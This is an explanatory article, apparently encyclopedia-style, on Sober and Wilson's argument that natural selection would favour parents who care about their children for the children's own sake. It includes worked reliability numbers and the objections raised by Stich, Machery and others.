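# Evolutionary arguments that natural selection would produce genuinely altruistic desires

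## What is the dispute about, and where could evolution bear on it?

People help one another, often at a cost to themselves, and philosophers have argued about why since at least Plato. Psychological egoists hold that everyone ultimately acts for their own good, and that concern for anybody else is a means to it. Psychological altruists hold that people sometimes want another person's good for its own sake. Thomas Hobbes sided with the egoists in 1651, writing that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". Joseph Butler, David Hume and Adam Smith disagreed with him. Both views are about what human motives are, not what they ought to be, but the answer matters to ethics. Kant thought that conduct has true moral worth only when a person acts from duty. John Doris, Stephen Stich and their co-authors conclude in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches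 to Altruism* that if egoism is true, no human conduct has ever had moral worth in Kant's sense.

Most evolutionary arguments in this dispute are meant to support egoism by making psychological altruism look unlikely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, however, argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that natural selection is unlikely to have given human beings purely egoistic motives. They based their argument, which they called provisional, on the way parents look after their children. Judging what it could establish requires first separating two meanings of "altruism".

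### Two senses of altruism

Biologists call a behaviour evolutionarily altruistic if it lowers the reproductive success of the organism that performs it and raises that of another, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) measures reproductive success by expected number of offspring. An agent is psychologically altruistic if it has at least some ultimate desires for the well-being of others. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake.

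Neither kind of altruism implies the other. A trait that made some paramecia (single-celled pond organisms) die early when food ran short, leaving more for their neighbours, would be evolutionarily altruistic, even though paramecia have no desires. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, allows that even a plant could be an altruist in this sense. A mother who wants her baby to thrive, and wants it for no further reason, is a psychological altruist. Her care is not evolutionarily altruistic, because a baby who survives adds to her reproductive success.

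In everyday speech, "altruistic" has a third, looser sense. People call a mother bear altruistic when she risks her life to protect her cubs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on altruism gives this as an example of a usage that implies nothing about whether she acts for the cubs' sake. The usage also doesn't imply that she has fewer offspring as a result.

Writers also differ over how to count reproductive success. Sober and Wilson use individual fitness, which is the organism's own reproduction. The biologist Foster (2008) uses the same measure in *Altruism* but calls it direct fitness. Stich prefers inclusive fitness, which is an organism's own reproductive success plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. The choice can change whether an act counts as altruistic. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own so that her full sister,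 whose relatedness to her is ½, can raise three more. Her individual fitness falls by one, so she has behaved altruistically on Sober and Wilson's definition. Her inclusive fitness changes by −1 + (½ × 3) = +½, so she has not on Stich's. The two measures normally agree about a parent who feeds her own child, so the difference matters little while the argument concerns only parents.

Evolutionary altruism has long puzzled biologists. If a tendency to help others at the expense of one's own reproduction is heritable, one would expect it to become rarer over the generations, because those who have it leave fewer descendants than those who only benefit from it. Some theorists, including Sober and Wilson, have built models in which it can spread anyway. Others suspect that every apparent case will turn out not to be altruism when examined closely. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974,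 "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". But hypocrisy is a fault of motive, so counting someone's offspring cannot show that they are a hypocrite.

Richard Dawkins made a similar slip in *The Selfish Gene* when he wrote that "we are born selfish", a sentence he later asked readers to disregard. Joshua May discusses the slip in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* and answers it with the example of thirst. Perhaps people want water only because ancestors who wanted water left more descendants. A thirsty person still wants water, and she need not think about spreading her genes. Evolution may explain why people have a desire, but what the desire is for is a separate question. This counts against quick arguments for egoism, and it also rules out any quick argument that kind motives must exist because kindness is useful.

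### Ultimate desires

Both sides accept that parents want their children to do well. They disagree about where that desire sits in a parent's reasoning.

On the account that Stich and many others use, practical reasoning is a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce or sustain another desire. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the espresso bar on Main Street, so she comes to want to go there. Because she also believes that Main Street is two blocks north, she then comes to want to walk north. Eventually the process produces a desire so simple that she just acts on it. Her desire to walk north is instrumental, meaning that she has it only because she believes that satisfying it will help to satisfy another desire. If she learned that the bar had closed, she would normally stop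 wanting to walk north.

Unless the chain of desires runs in a circle or goes back forever, some desires must come from something other than practical reasoning. These are the ultimate desires. The woman's desire for espresso might be one of them, or it might depend on a desire for a pleasant taste or for staying awake through a meeting. Someone who watched her walk north could not tell which.

The same uncertainty arises over a father who gives medicine to his feverish daughter. Here are two accounts of what moves him:

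- He wants her to get well, for its own sake. He believes the medicine will help, so he wants to give it to her.
- He wants to be free of distress, for its own sake. He believes he will feel wretched until she gets well, so he wants her to get well. He believes the medicine will help, so he wants to give it to her.

The second account adds a desire and a belief to the beginning of the first. Psychological altruists think the first account is sometimes complete, while psychological egoists think something like the second is always true, whether or not the father is aware of it.

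### Egoism, hedonism and pluralism

Egoism is the thesis that all ultimate desires are for one's own good. Some egoists allow a wide range of these, including desires for survival, wealth, power and prestige. Psychological hedonists, of whom Jeremy Bentham is the best known, allow only the desires for one's own pleasure and freedom from pain. Sober and Wilson chose to argue against hedonism because they thought it the version of egoism hardest to refute. The difficulty is that a hedonist can explain almost any act of kindness the way Abraham Lincoln supposedly explained rescuing some piglets from drowning. Lincoln had been arguing that everyone is self-interested, and his companion said the rescue refuted him. Lincoln replied that he would have had "no peace of mind all day" if he had left them.

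The rival to egoism is motivational pluralism, the view that people have both self-directed and other-directed ultimate desires. A pluralist can accept that parents enjoy their children's company, dread feeling guilty and sometimes help in order to look good. Egoism is the claim that all ultimate desires are self-directed, while psychological altruism is the claim that some are directed at the welfare of others, so a single ultimate desire for another person's welfare is enough to make egoism false.

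Refuting egoism would not by itself prove altruism, however. Butler observed that a vengeful person wants his enemy to suffer, which is a desire for neither his own good nor anyone else's. Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is that chimpanzees hold a tea party in the cathedral. If people had ultimate desires like these and none for the welfare of others, egoism and altruism would both be false. A defender of altruism therefore has to show that at least some ultimate desires are for the welfare of others.

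There is a tempting shortcut to egoism which goes like this. Everybody acts on their own desires, so everybody is out for their own satisfaction, so everybody is self-interested. The trouble is the word "satisfaction". May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, follows Sober and Wilson in separating the feeling of satisfaction from satisfaction in a logical sense, which is only a matter of the desired thing coming true. A dying man may want his daughter to finish school. If she finishes after his death, things have gone as he wanted, and he feels nothing. The desire was his and the benefit is hers. (Self-interest is also a different thing from selfishness. Someone who wants a well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody has a self-interested desire and has done no wrong.)

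Desires that concern both oneself and another person are harder to classify. Sober and Wilson sorted desires by whom they are about, and put those about both self and other into a third category, neither egoistic nor altruistic. May disagrees, giving the example of a driver, Nate, who sees a woman trapped under a car and has an ultimate desire that he help her. Nate's desire is partly about himself, but fulfilling it requires that she benefit, not that he does, so May counts it as altruistic.

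This matters for parents because the ultimate desire Stich gives the altruistic parent in his diagram, "I do what will be most helpful for my child", mentions both parent and child. Sober and Wilson's own sorting would not count this desire as altruistic, but May's test does, because it depends on whose benefit the desire requires, and that seems the right result. Some vagueness probably remains. Stich and two colleagues argued in 2010 that a desire to be the very person who relieves a friend's suffering is hard to classify either way.

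### Why look to evolution at all?

Sober and Wilson turned to natural selection because they thought other ways of settling whether people have altruistic desires had failed. Butler had argued that people get pleasure from food only because they already want food, so pleasure cannot be all they want. Sober and Wilson replied that the desire for food might itself be a means to pleasure. Introspection is also unreliable, since people have poor access to many of their own motives. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson ran experiments and found, for example, that people who feel strong empathy for someone in distress tend to help even when they could easily walk away. He tentatively concluded that empathy produces altruistic motives. Sober and Wilson were unconvinced because, according to Brunero's *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (2002), they thought one can always invent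 some psychological benefit that the helper gets from helping. May thinks they conceded too much, and argues that one of their strongest alternatives to Batson's explanation is not egoistic. According to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Batson's findings "are not conclusive", partly because nobody has systematically tested whether his subjects helped because they feared punishment by God.

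The evolutionary approach starts from the fact that a motive is a proximate mechanism, meaning something inside an organism that produces its behaviour, as thirst produces drinking. Biologists distinguish this from the evolutionary reason the behaviour exists, which they often call the "ultimate" cause. The terms are confusing here because an ultimate desire is a proximate cause. If individuals in some ancestral population differed in their motives, if offspring tended to inherit the differences, and if the differences affected how many offspring survived, then selection could make one kind of motive more common, just as it could with the shape of a beak. So it is at least sensible to ask which motives selection would have favoured.

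The question is also delicate because selection does not act directly on an animal's motives. It can favour one motive over another only if they lead the animal to behave differently or take different amounts of resources to develop and maintain. Suppose the two fathers described above would give exactly the same care in every circumstance they ever met, and their minds took the same resources to develop and maintain. Selection would then favour neither, even though only one is an altruist. An evolutionary argument for altruistic motives therefore has to identify a difference in the behaviour the two motives produce or in the resources they require.

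### Why parents?

Sober and Wilson looked for that difference in parental care. They had a good case to work with, partly because care plainly raises the parent's own fitness. Human children need a lot of help for many years, and a parent who fails to provide it runs a serious risk of having no grandchildren. We can therefore explain why parents feed their babies without settling how self-sacrifice could evolve, and Stich, who approves of the choice, says that worries about whether evolutionary altruism exists can wait. There is also good reason to expect that selection has acted on whatever produces parental care. That would be much harder to argue in the case of, say, donations to a distant famine.

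It makes sense to look for altruism in parental care, even though caring for children greatly increases parents' fitness, because the dispute is about desires, not fitness. Egoism is a claim about all ultimate desires, so it is false if parents have an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, even if people are thoroughly self-interested towards everyone else. How much people care about strangers would remain an open question.

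Sober and Wilson assume that human parents look after their children because of desires they have. This is plausible, but some helping may not work that way. The psychologists Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett proposed in 2015 that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past, or through innate dispositions that served their ancestors well. Such behaviour might involve no ultimate desire, in which case neither egoists nor altruists would have described it correctly. Parental care is unlikely to be wholly like this, though, because much of it seems to involve planning, such as finding a doctor or saving for school fees.

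If we grant the assumption, the remaining question is whether the parent's desire for the child's welfare is ultimate or serves a desire for pleasure and freedom from pain. Sober and Wilson claim that a parent who wants the child's welfare for its own sake, perhaps alongside other things, will provide care more dependably than one who wants it only because of how it makes them feel.

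## Why would selection favour parents who care about their children for the children's sake?

The father with the feverish daughter needs some internal mechanism that makes him look after her when he notices she is ill. Sober and Wilson (1998), in *Unto others*, treat this as a design problem and compare how well several possible solutions would work. To keep the comparison simple, they begin with an organism that has no desires.

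### A bacterium that must avoid oxygen

Suppose a marine bacterium has to stay away from oxygen, and water near the surface contains more oxygen than deeper water. It could have a device that responds to oxygen and makes it swim away, or one that responds to depth and makes it swim down whenever it drifts too high. A bacterium with the depth device never detects oxygen, but it survives because deep water is usually safe.

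The oxygen detector is a direct solution because it responds to what the bacterium has to avoid. The depth detector is indirect because depth is only a proxy for oxygen and does not itself harm or help the bacterium.

Sober and Wilson judge rival devices by their availability, reliability and energetic efficiency. A device is available if some members of the ancestral population had it, since selection can only spread variants that already exist. If no bacterium ever had an oxygen detector, selection could not favour it over a depth detector, however useful it might have been. A device is reliable to the extent that it produces the right behaviour when it matters, which here means keeping the bacterium out of oxygen. A device is efficient if it takes little energy to build and maintain, which leaves more for other uses such as reproduction. Selection can therefore favour a mediocre device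 over an excellent one that needs much more energy.

If both devices were available and required the same resources, though, selection would favour the more reliable one. The argument here relies on two general principles. One is that a direct device is more reliable than an indirect one if the proxy is imperfect and the direct device detects its target at least as well as the indirect device detects the proxy.

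Both conditions matter. If deeper water always contained less oxygen, swimming away from shallow water would be exactly as safe as swimming away from oxygen. But if, for example, a current carried oxygen-rich water to the bottom, a bacterium that relied on a depth detector would stay there. If such currents were rare, though, a crude oxygen detector that often failed to respond might do worse than a very accurate depth detector.

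The other principle is that two devices are better than one. A bacterium with both detectors can swim away when either responds, so a failure in one need not be fatal. This is true only if the devices don't interfere with each other. If simultaneous signals made the bacterium swim in circles, it would be better off with one detector. The devices also have to fail at different times, at least occasionally, because two detectors that always failed together would be no safer than one.

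### Three kinds of parent

In the argument about parents, the child's need for help takes the place of oxygen, and the parent's own pleasure and pain take the place of depth. Sober and Wilson compare three rules on which a parent might act:

- The hedonist helps her child if and only if she expects helping to give her the best balance of pleasure over pain.
- The altruist helps her child if and only if she expects helping to be best for the child.
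- The pluralist cares about both things for their own sake, and either concern can move her to help.

These rules cover only decisions about looking after the child.

If a child falls through the ice on a lake while a parent is watching, the parent has to realise that the child is in danger, whichever rule she follows. If she is an altruist, she already wants the child to be safe, so she only needs to work out what would help, such as crawling out with a branch.

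A hedonist will also crawl out with the branch, but only if two more things happen. Her belief that the child is drowning has to make her feel terrible, and she has to expect that rescuing the child would relieve that feeling enough to make up for the cold and the risk. A pluralist has both the altruist's reason for going and the hedonist's.

All three parents will probably help. They behave differently only when one of the hedonist's extra steps fails. Suppose the parent understands that her child is drowning but feels calm because of shock or exhaustion. The altruist still has a reason to help, but the hedonist doesn't unless she expects to feel bad later.

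In one respect, the case for the direct solution is stronger here than it was for the bacterium. A depth detector can work in a bacterium that has no way to detect oxygen, so it might be accurate when an oxygen detector would not be. But a hedonistic parent feels distress about her child because she believes the child is in trouble, so if she fails to notice the trouble, she won't feel the distress. She can therefore make every perceptual error an altruist can, and her belief may also fail to produce the distress.

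In this description, the hedonist wants to end distress she already feels. She might instead feel nothing yet and act because she expects to feel guilt or grief later. Sober and Wilson think the same argument would apply. The parent would no longer depend on feeling distress at the right moment, but she would depend on a correct belief about how she will feel.

### When pain is the direct solution

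The reasoning so far does not favour concern for others as such, and in some cases it favours hedonism. Sober and Wilson contrast the parent with a person who burns her finger. She needs to pull the finger away before the injury gets worse. The pain comes first, and only then does she come to believe that her finger is burning, often because it hurts.

A person who didn't mind pain might still have an ultimate desire to keep her fingers in good condition. If she touched a hot stove, she would have to feel the pain, infer that the stove was damaging her finger, and then act on her desire. That inference takes time and could go wrong, and someone who simply wants the pain to stop doesn't need to make it. So the hedonistic rule is the direct solution for burned fingers.

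When a child falls into a lake, the parent normally sees what has happened and then feels distress, so the distress isn't how she learns of the danger. A rule that makes her wait for the distress adds a step between seeing the danger and acting.

This also helps explain why Sober and Wilson argue for pluralism rather than the view that parents are pure altruists. Wanting to avoid pain helps animals solve many problems, and it would be odd for people to have lost that desire when they became parents. The realistic alternatives are that our ancestors kept relying on pleasure and pain alone to look after their children, or that they also acquired an ultimate desire for their children's welfare.

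### How much distress is enough?

Sober and Wilson think it very unlikely that distress would match a parent's beliefs about her children perfectly. Their second worry is that the distress might be too weak. If a parent only ever acts for her own pleasure and freedom from pain, her distress at her child's troubles has to compete with everything else that could make her feel better or worse. When the baby is hungry, she has to feel bad enough to get out of a warm bed.

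In a hedonistic design, the pleasure of seeing one's children do well has to exceed any other pleasure that might tempt a parent away at the wrong moment, such as chocolate ice cream or a temple massage, to use Sober and Wilson's examples. The design therefore has to get the relative amounts of many feelings right, which they suggest "may require some tricky engineering".

They use this point against the idea that hedonism is the simpler hypothesis. Under hedonism, people want very few things for their own sake, but such a creature would need a complicated arrangement of feelings and instrumental desires to look after its children as well as human parents do. The comparison has to include how this complexity affects fitness.

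An altruistic desire also has to be strong, since parents have other things to do besides look after their children. Sober and Wilson distinguish between pluralists who put themselves first when their own good conflicts with someone else's and pluralists who put the other person first. Neven Sesardic, who reviewed their book in 1999, argues that these are not really different kinds of people, because the same person can put himself first in one situation and others first in another. He might play tennis when he could be volunteering at his daughter's school, but drop the tennis at once if there were an emergency there.

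If Sesardic is right, a pluralist parent can sometimes put her own good before her child's, for example by sleeping through mild grumbling from the cot. The reliability argument requires only that her concern for the child outweigh her concern for herself when the danger is serious.

### What happens when helping disappoints?

A hedonist wants to help her child only because she believes that helping will make her feel better, and that belief could be false. Suppose she gets up four times a night to comfort a baby with colic. The baby eventually settles each time, but getting up is so miserable that she would have felt better staying in bed with earplugs in. If she learns from experience, she should become less inclined to get up.

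Sober and Wilson think that people generally lose an instrumental desire once they learn that acting on it won't get them what they ultimately want. For example, someone who wants to walk north only to reach an espresso bar stops wanting to when she learns that the bar has closed. So a hedonist who kept finding that parental care neither brought her pleasure nor spared her pain would keep her desire to help only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

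Stich points out, however, that a parent whose help brings her no relief might conclude only that she chose the wrong way to help. She would then try something else and still believe that helping makes her feel better. The problem arises if she concludes that she doesn't feel better even when she helps successfully.

An altruist can also learn from bad nights that rocking doesn't soothe this particular baby, or that feeding does. But she didn't want the baby to be comfortable in order to improve her own mood, so she has no reason to stop wanting it when her mood doesn't improve. She may be exhausted and resentful, and may sometimes stay in bed, but her desire doesn't depend on a belief that a run of bad nights could refute.

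This failure is also more serious than an occasional failure to feel distress. A parent who feels unusually calm one evening may neglect her child that evening, but if she permanently loses the belief that helping will make her feel better, she has no reason to help at all. As Stich says, the hedonistic system "simply crashes". He finds this the most powerful of the reliability considerations, though it does not persuade him.

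### Why have both motives?

The arguments about distress and disappointment suggest that an altruistic desire would be more dependable than a hedonistic one. To explain why a parent would have both, Sober and Wilson return to the principle that two devices are better than one.

A pluralist who believes that her child needs help may be moved to give it by an ultimate desire for the child's welfare or by her own feelings. If each motive makes help more likely by itself, and the two work at least somewhat independently, a parent with both is more likely to help than a parent with only one. For example, a mother who is too tired to feel much distress when her baby cries may still get up because the baby needs her. She may also get up because she can't bear the noise, even when the baby's needs seem less pressing than her own.

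Sober and Wilson call the pluralist's mind a "multiply connected control device" and note that such devices have often evolved. Engineers also build backup systems into machines such as the space shuttle, where a single failure could be disastrous. The death of a child is a disaster for a parent's reproductive success, so backup systems might be worth having for parental care too.

The pluralist's backup motive helps only if she believes her child needs help, because both of her motives depend on that belief. If she is looking the other way when the ice breaks, neither will lead her to attempt a rescue.

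### Availability and efficiency

Selection would not favour altruistic desires for their greater reliability if no ancestral parent ever had one, or if they took too many resources to maintain. Sesardic therefore describes the argument as having two steps. Sober and Wilson first argue that parents with an altruistic or partly altruistic psychology would be fitter because they would look after their children more reliably. They then argue that this psychology was probably available to our ancestors.

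The argument for availability is that a hedonist who looks after her children already has the mental resources that an altruist needs. She can recognise that her child is in trouble, want her child to be well (though only as a means to feeling better), and reason from what she wants to what she should do. To become a pluralist, she would only need to want her child to be well for the child's own sake.

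This argument seems plausible. It shows that a hedonistic ancestor would have been close to being a pluralist, in that she already had the necessary concepts and abilities. It doesn't show that a mutation making the change ever occurred, but the same is true of most hypotheses about how ancient minds evolved, and a small change is at least more likely than a large one.

On efficiency, Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that an altruistic mechanism would need more energy than a hedonistic one. Both need a brain that can form beliefs and desires, and it is hard to see why a desire should use up more calories when it is ultimate than when it is instrumental. (Later writers have based a separate argument for altruism on the effort it takes to reason about one's own advantage.)

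A pure altruist might need fewer resources because she does without the connection between her child's troubles and her own distress. A pluralist keeps that connection and also has an ultimate desire for the child's welfare, so she lacks this advantage. If maintaining the extra desire takes any resources at all, selection will favour it only if the gain in her reliability as a parent outweighs that burden.

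### An illustration with numbers

Sober and Wilson argue in general terms, but made-up numbers can illustrate how much the reliability of altruists, hedonists and pluralists might differ. Suppose a parent notices her child's need with a probability of 0.95. If she is an altruist, noticing leads her to help with a probability of 0.9. If she is a hedonist, noticing has to cause distress and the distress has to lead her to help, and each of these links works with a probability of 0.9. A pluralist has both routes, which work independently once she has noticed the need, and she helps if at least one succeeds.

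| Parent | Probability that she helps | Needs she fails to meet, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.770 | about 230 |
| Altruist | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 145 |
| Pluralist | 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.19) ≈ 0.932 | about 68 |

The 0.19 in the last row is the probability that the hedonistic route fails, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9. Each parent doesn't notice 50 of the 1,000 needs and so can't meet them, which means even the pluralist can't do better than 0.95.

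Differences of this size could matter a great deal to selection. Suppose that every child urgently needs help ten times while growing up, and that one in ten failures to help is fatal. About 79 per cent of the hedonists' children would then survive these emergencies, compared with 86 per cent of the altruists' and 93 per cent of the pluralists'. If one parent in a hundred were an altruist and the rest were hedonists, and children always inherited their parents' motives, altruists would make up half of the population after a little over 50 generations, assuming the two groups did not differ in other ways.

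The calculation involves only competition between individual parents. The first half of *Unto Others* defends the much more controversial idea that selection among groups can spread behaviour that puts the individual at a disadvantage, but a review in the London Review of Books notes that the argument about parents does not depend on it.

The result depends on the probabilities of the individual links. Let *a* be the probability that an altruist helps once she has noticed the need, *d* the probability that noticing it distresses the hedonist, and *h* the probability that this distress leads the hedonist to help. The altruist is more reliable exactly when *a* is greater than *d* × *h*, which is always true if *a* is at least as large as *h* and *d* is less than 1. These conditions match those in the bacterium example, where the direct link is at least as good as its rival and the proxy is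 imperfect.

If *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and everything else stays the same, the altruist helps with a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, slightly below the hedonist's 0.770. The break-even value of *a* is 0.81. The argument therefore has to show that distress is an unreliable intermediary and also assume that wanting a child to be well, for the child's own sake, moves parents to act nearly as dependably as distress does. That assumption could fail, because an ultimate desire for a good thing can be rather weak.

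Pluralism produces help more reliably than pure altruism when the altruistic link is weak. When *a* is 0.8, the pluralist still helps with a probability of about 0.914, well above either of the other two. This helps Sober and Wilson's case, since they defend pluralism.

But a backup motive need not be altruistic. A hedonist could have two independent routes to helping, one based on her distress at the child's crying and the other on her dread of what the neighbours would say. If the second route is as good as the first, she helps with a probability of 0.95 × (1 − 0.19 × 0.19), or about 0.916. This is lower than the original pluralist's 0.932 but slightly higher than the 0.914 of the pluralist with the weaker altruistic link. The principle that two devices are better than one therefore supports having a backup. To show that the backup should be an altruistic desire, Sober and Wilson still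 need the claim that the direct route is better.

The benefit of a backup also shrinks if the routes tend to fail together. Exhaustion, for example, might dull both a parent's distress and her concern for the child. In the extreme case, the hedonistic route would work only when the altruistic route also worked, so the pluralist would help with a probability of 0.855, the same as the altruist.

Finally, having two routes to helping can make a parent help more often when the child doesn't need it. Suppose each route misfires on 5 per cent of the occasions when the child is fine. If the routes are independent, a parent with both will help needlessly on 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 per cent of those occasions, nearly twice as often as a parent with one.

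Whether that is a good trade depends on how common real needs are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Adding the hedonistic route to the altruistic one raises the chance of meeting a real need by about 7.7 percentage points and the chance of a false alarm by 4.75 points. If the child really needs help on one occasion in a hundred, the extra route is worthwhile only when failing to meet a real need is at least 61 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm. This condition seems easy to meet when missing a real need could mean losing the child and a false alarm only means getting up to look into a cot. It would be harder to meet if every false alarm meant abandoning a day's hunting.

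The London Review of Books reviewer thinks the argument is incomplete for roughly this reason. He asks whether Sober and Wilson have a precise model of how different motives would raise or lower reproductive success, and whether a mechanism for wanting others to do well might affect behaviour in situations that have nothing to do with one's own children. A mother's concern for her baby would make her care for it reliably, but if it also led her to feed the neighbours' babies, she would be giving away food that her own children could have used.

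## How well does the reliability argument stand up to its critics?

Stephen Stich accepts much of what Sober and Wilson say about parents, but he doubts that an altruistic parent would be more reliable than a hedonistic one. Sober and Wilson had only sketched how each might work, so Stich set out more fully which beliefs, feelings and desires a hedonistic parent would need.

Armin Schulz (2011) defends Sober and Wilson in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*. He thinks their case "remains compelling", because some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and the others are too weak to support all of Stich's conclusions.

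### Present pain and future pain

The altruist in Stich's account believes that her child needs help, works out what would help most, and does it because she has an ultimate desire to do whatever will help her child most. His hedonists have the same desire and reason from it in the same way, but for them the desire is instrumental. Stich describes two ways it could arise from a desire for pleasure and freedom from pain.

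A future-pain hedonist believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't do what is most helpful for her child. She wants to avoid feeling bad, so she wants to help. She can be calm while she reasons this way. Suppose a school rings a father at work to say that his daughter has a fever. He may feel little during the call, but know that he would be miserable all evening if he left her at school.

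A present-pain hedonist, who already feels bad and acts to make the feeling stop, has to go through more steps. Her belief that her child needs help has to cause distress. She then has to notice the distress and recognise that her child's trouble is causing it. She also has to believe that when she feels bad for this reason, doing what is most helpful will end the feeling. She needs all of this before she can conclude that helping now would make her feel better.

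| What the parent needs | Altruist | Future-pain hedonist | Present-pain hedonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about what the child needs and what would help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distress at the time | No | No | Yes |
| A belief about why she is distressed | No | No | Yes |
| A belief linking help to her own feelings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ultimate desire behind the help | To do what is most helpful for the child | Pleasure and freedom from pain | Pleasure and freedom from pain |

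The third row adds a way of failing that Sober and Wilson might have emphasized more. A father may feel wretched because his baby is crying, but blame his job. He then has no reason to expect that tending to the baby would make him feel better. A future-pain hedonist can't make this mistake, because he isn't trying to explain a feeling he already has.

Sober and Wilson thought that their reasoning applied to both kinds of hedonist. Whether it does depends on which of their arguments we consider.

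### When the distress does not come

Sober and Wilson think it very unlikely that a parent would feel distress every time she believed her child was in trouble. Stich agrees, since almost every psychological mechanism sometimes fails. But he doesn't think it follows that selection would have favoured altruists, because many useful mechanisms depend on imperfect links between beliefs and feelings.

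Fear is his main example. When someone believes there is a tiger on the path, she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her run. In principle, she could do without fear if she had an ultimate desire to protect herself whenever she believed she was in danger. Anger and disgust are similar. Human beings evolved these emotions anyway, so Sober and Wilson need a further reason to think parental care is different, and he finds none in their book.

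This is a good reply to the claim that selection would avoid any mechanism that depends on feelings. It gives less support to hedonism, because a hedonist needs more than a link between belief and feeling. Someone's fear of a tiger may make her run because she wants to get away from the tiger, rather than because she wants to stop feeling afraid.

Parental distress might work in the same way. When a mother sees her child fall through the ice, her alarm might directly cause a desire for the child to be safe, without any reasoning about how to feel better. If practical reasoning neither produces nor sustains that desire, it is ultimate and she is an altruist, even though her own distress caused it. The comparison with fear would support hedonism only if people ran from tigers in order to relieve their own fear.

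Stich also points out that a future-pain hedonist doesn't need the link. She can help her child without feeling distress, as long as she believes she would feel bad later if she didn't.

That seems right about any single occasion. Over the years, though, whether neglect actually made her feel guilty would matter too. If she ignores her child one evening and doesn't feel the guilt she expected, she has some evidence that her belief was false. After enough evenings like that, she might stop believing that neglect leads to guilt, and her child would then be harmed because her feelings were unreliable.

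### How strong the motive has to be

A present-pain hedonist's distress also has to be strong enough, which Sober and Wilson thought would be hard for selection to achieve. Stich again compares it with fear. A person has to fear a tiger much more than stubbing her toe as she runs away. Selection evidently made those fears about the right strength, so it could presumably have done the same for a parent's distress.

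He also reports a simpler objection from the philosopher Edouard Machery. Sober and Wilson's altruist wants other things for their own sake besides her child's welfare. If her concern for the child is usually going to outweigh those other desires when it matters, selection has to adjust the strength of that concern as well.

Machery's point removes most of the difference between the two parents. A hedonist's distress should be mild when the baby grumbles and overwhelming when the baby stops breathing, and an altruist's concern should vary in the same way. In both cases, selection has to match the strength of the motive to the seriousness of the need and to the strength of the parent's other motives.

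The hedonist may still need one extra adjustment, because she is motivated by the relief she expects from helping. Suppose her baby's crying causes her ten units of distress, and getting out of bed would cause her seven. If she expects that comforting the baby will remove all ten, she gets up. If she thinks she will lie awake worrying afterwards, she may expect it to remove only six, and then she stays in bed. An altruist whose concern for the baby has a strength of ten would get up in both cases, provided she thought the baby would benefit.

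Stich says that the argument about strength, like the argument about missing distress, doesn't apply to the future-pain hedonist. He is right that she has no present distress for selection to adjust. But she won't leave a warm bed tonight if she expects to feel only slightly guilty tomorrow, so selection would need to adjust how bad she expects to feel.

### One heart, one liver and two motives

Sober and Wilson compared the pluralist's two motives to the backup systems on a space shuttle. Stich replies that the destruction of the shuttle *Columbia* shows that engineers often design crucial systems without backups. Bodies often lack them too. People have only one heart and one liver, and even a small stroke can disable someone.

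He argues that backups nearly always have disadvantages, and that Sober and Wilson gave no reason to believe the benefits of a second motive for parental care would outweigh them. He concludes that their argument about backups doesn't favour pluralism over pure hedonism, or even over pure altruism.

The examples from the body are less helpful than they look, because what has evolved can differ from what would be adaptive. People might well be fitter if they had two hearts. We may have only one because none of our ancestors ever had a working spare, so we can't infer from our single hearts that backups aren't worth having.

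The same distinction can be used against the comparison with fear. People feel fear, but they might have been better off with a direct desire for safety. Fear may well have evolved in animals that couldn't form such a desire, and their descendants may have kept it because it worked well enough.

But the distinction also creates a difficulty for Sober and Wilson, who want to show that our ancestors probably acquired altruistic desires, not merely that they would have benefited from having them. A second motive, like a second heart, could be useful and still fail to evolve.

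Defenders of the argument can reply that adding a second heart would be a much bigger change than adding an altruistic desire. A second heart would need its own blood vessels and room in the chest, and a partly formed one might be worse than none. A hedonistic parent already wants her child to be well, though only as a means to her own pleasure, so becoming a pluralist, who also wants this for the child's own sake, looks like a much smaller step. If that's right, our lack of a second heart is weak evidence about which motives would evolve.

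The question about a second motive's disadvantages remains, however, and listing more organs won't answer it. People have one heart but two kidneys, and neither fact shows how large those disadvantages would be or how much care the motive would add.

A hedonist can also have a backup motive, and Stich's two models provide one. A parent who normally acts to end her own distress could still act when exhaustion has dulled it, to avoid the guilt she expects to feel in the morning.

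Both of these routes to helping would still depend on the parent's desire for pleasure and freedom from pain. If she stopped caring how she felt, as may happen in severe depression, both would fail at once. A pluralist's desire for her child's welfare might survive, but this would give pluralism an advantage only if such failures happened often enough to affect selection and usually left concern for the child intact. Neither condition is obviously met, and severe depression can also make people withdraw from those they love.

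### A belief that could be lost

Each kind of hedonist needs a belief about how helping will affect her feelings. One believes that she will feel bad if she doesn't help, and the other that she will stop feeling bad if she does. Stich thinks the real danger for hedonism is that a parent could lose these beliefs in many ways, since they are ordinary beliefs about matters of fact.

Bad experiences could undermine a parent's belief that caring for a child will make them feel better, as when a mother keeps getting up for a baby with colic and only feels worse. Misleading evidence could have the same effect, and so could a theory, sensible or not. A father might read that people get over guilt much faster than they expect, or a mother might join a sect which teaches that its members are incapable of guilt. If either concluded that neglecting their children would not leave them with lasting guilt,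 a purely hedonistic motive for looking after them would disappear.

Stich grants that selection would have had a reason to favour altruism if the belief really were this fragile.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

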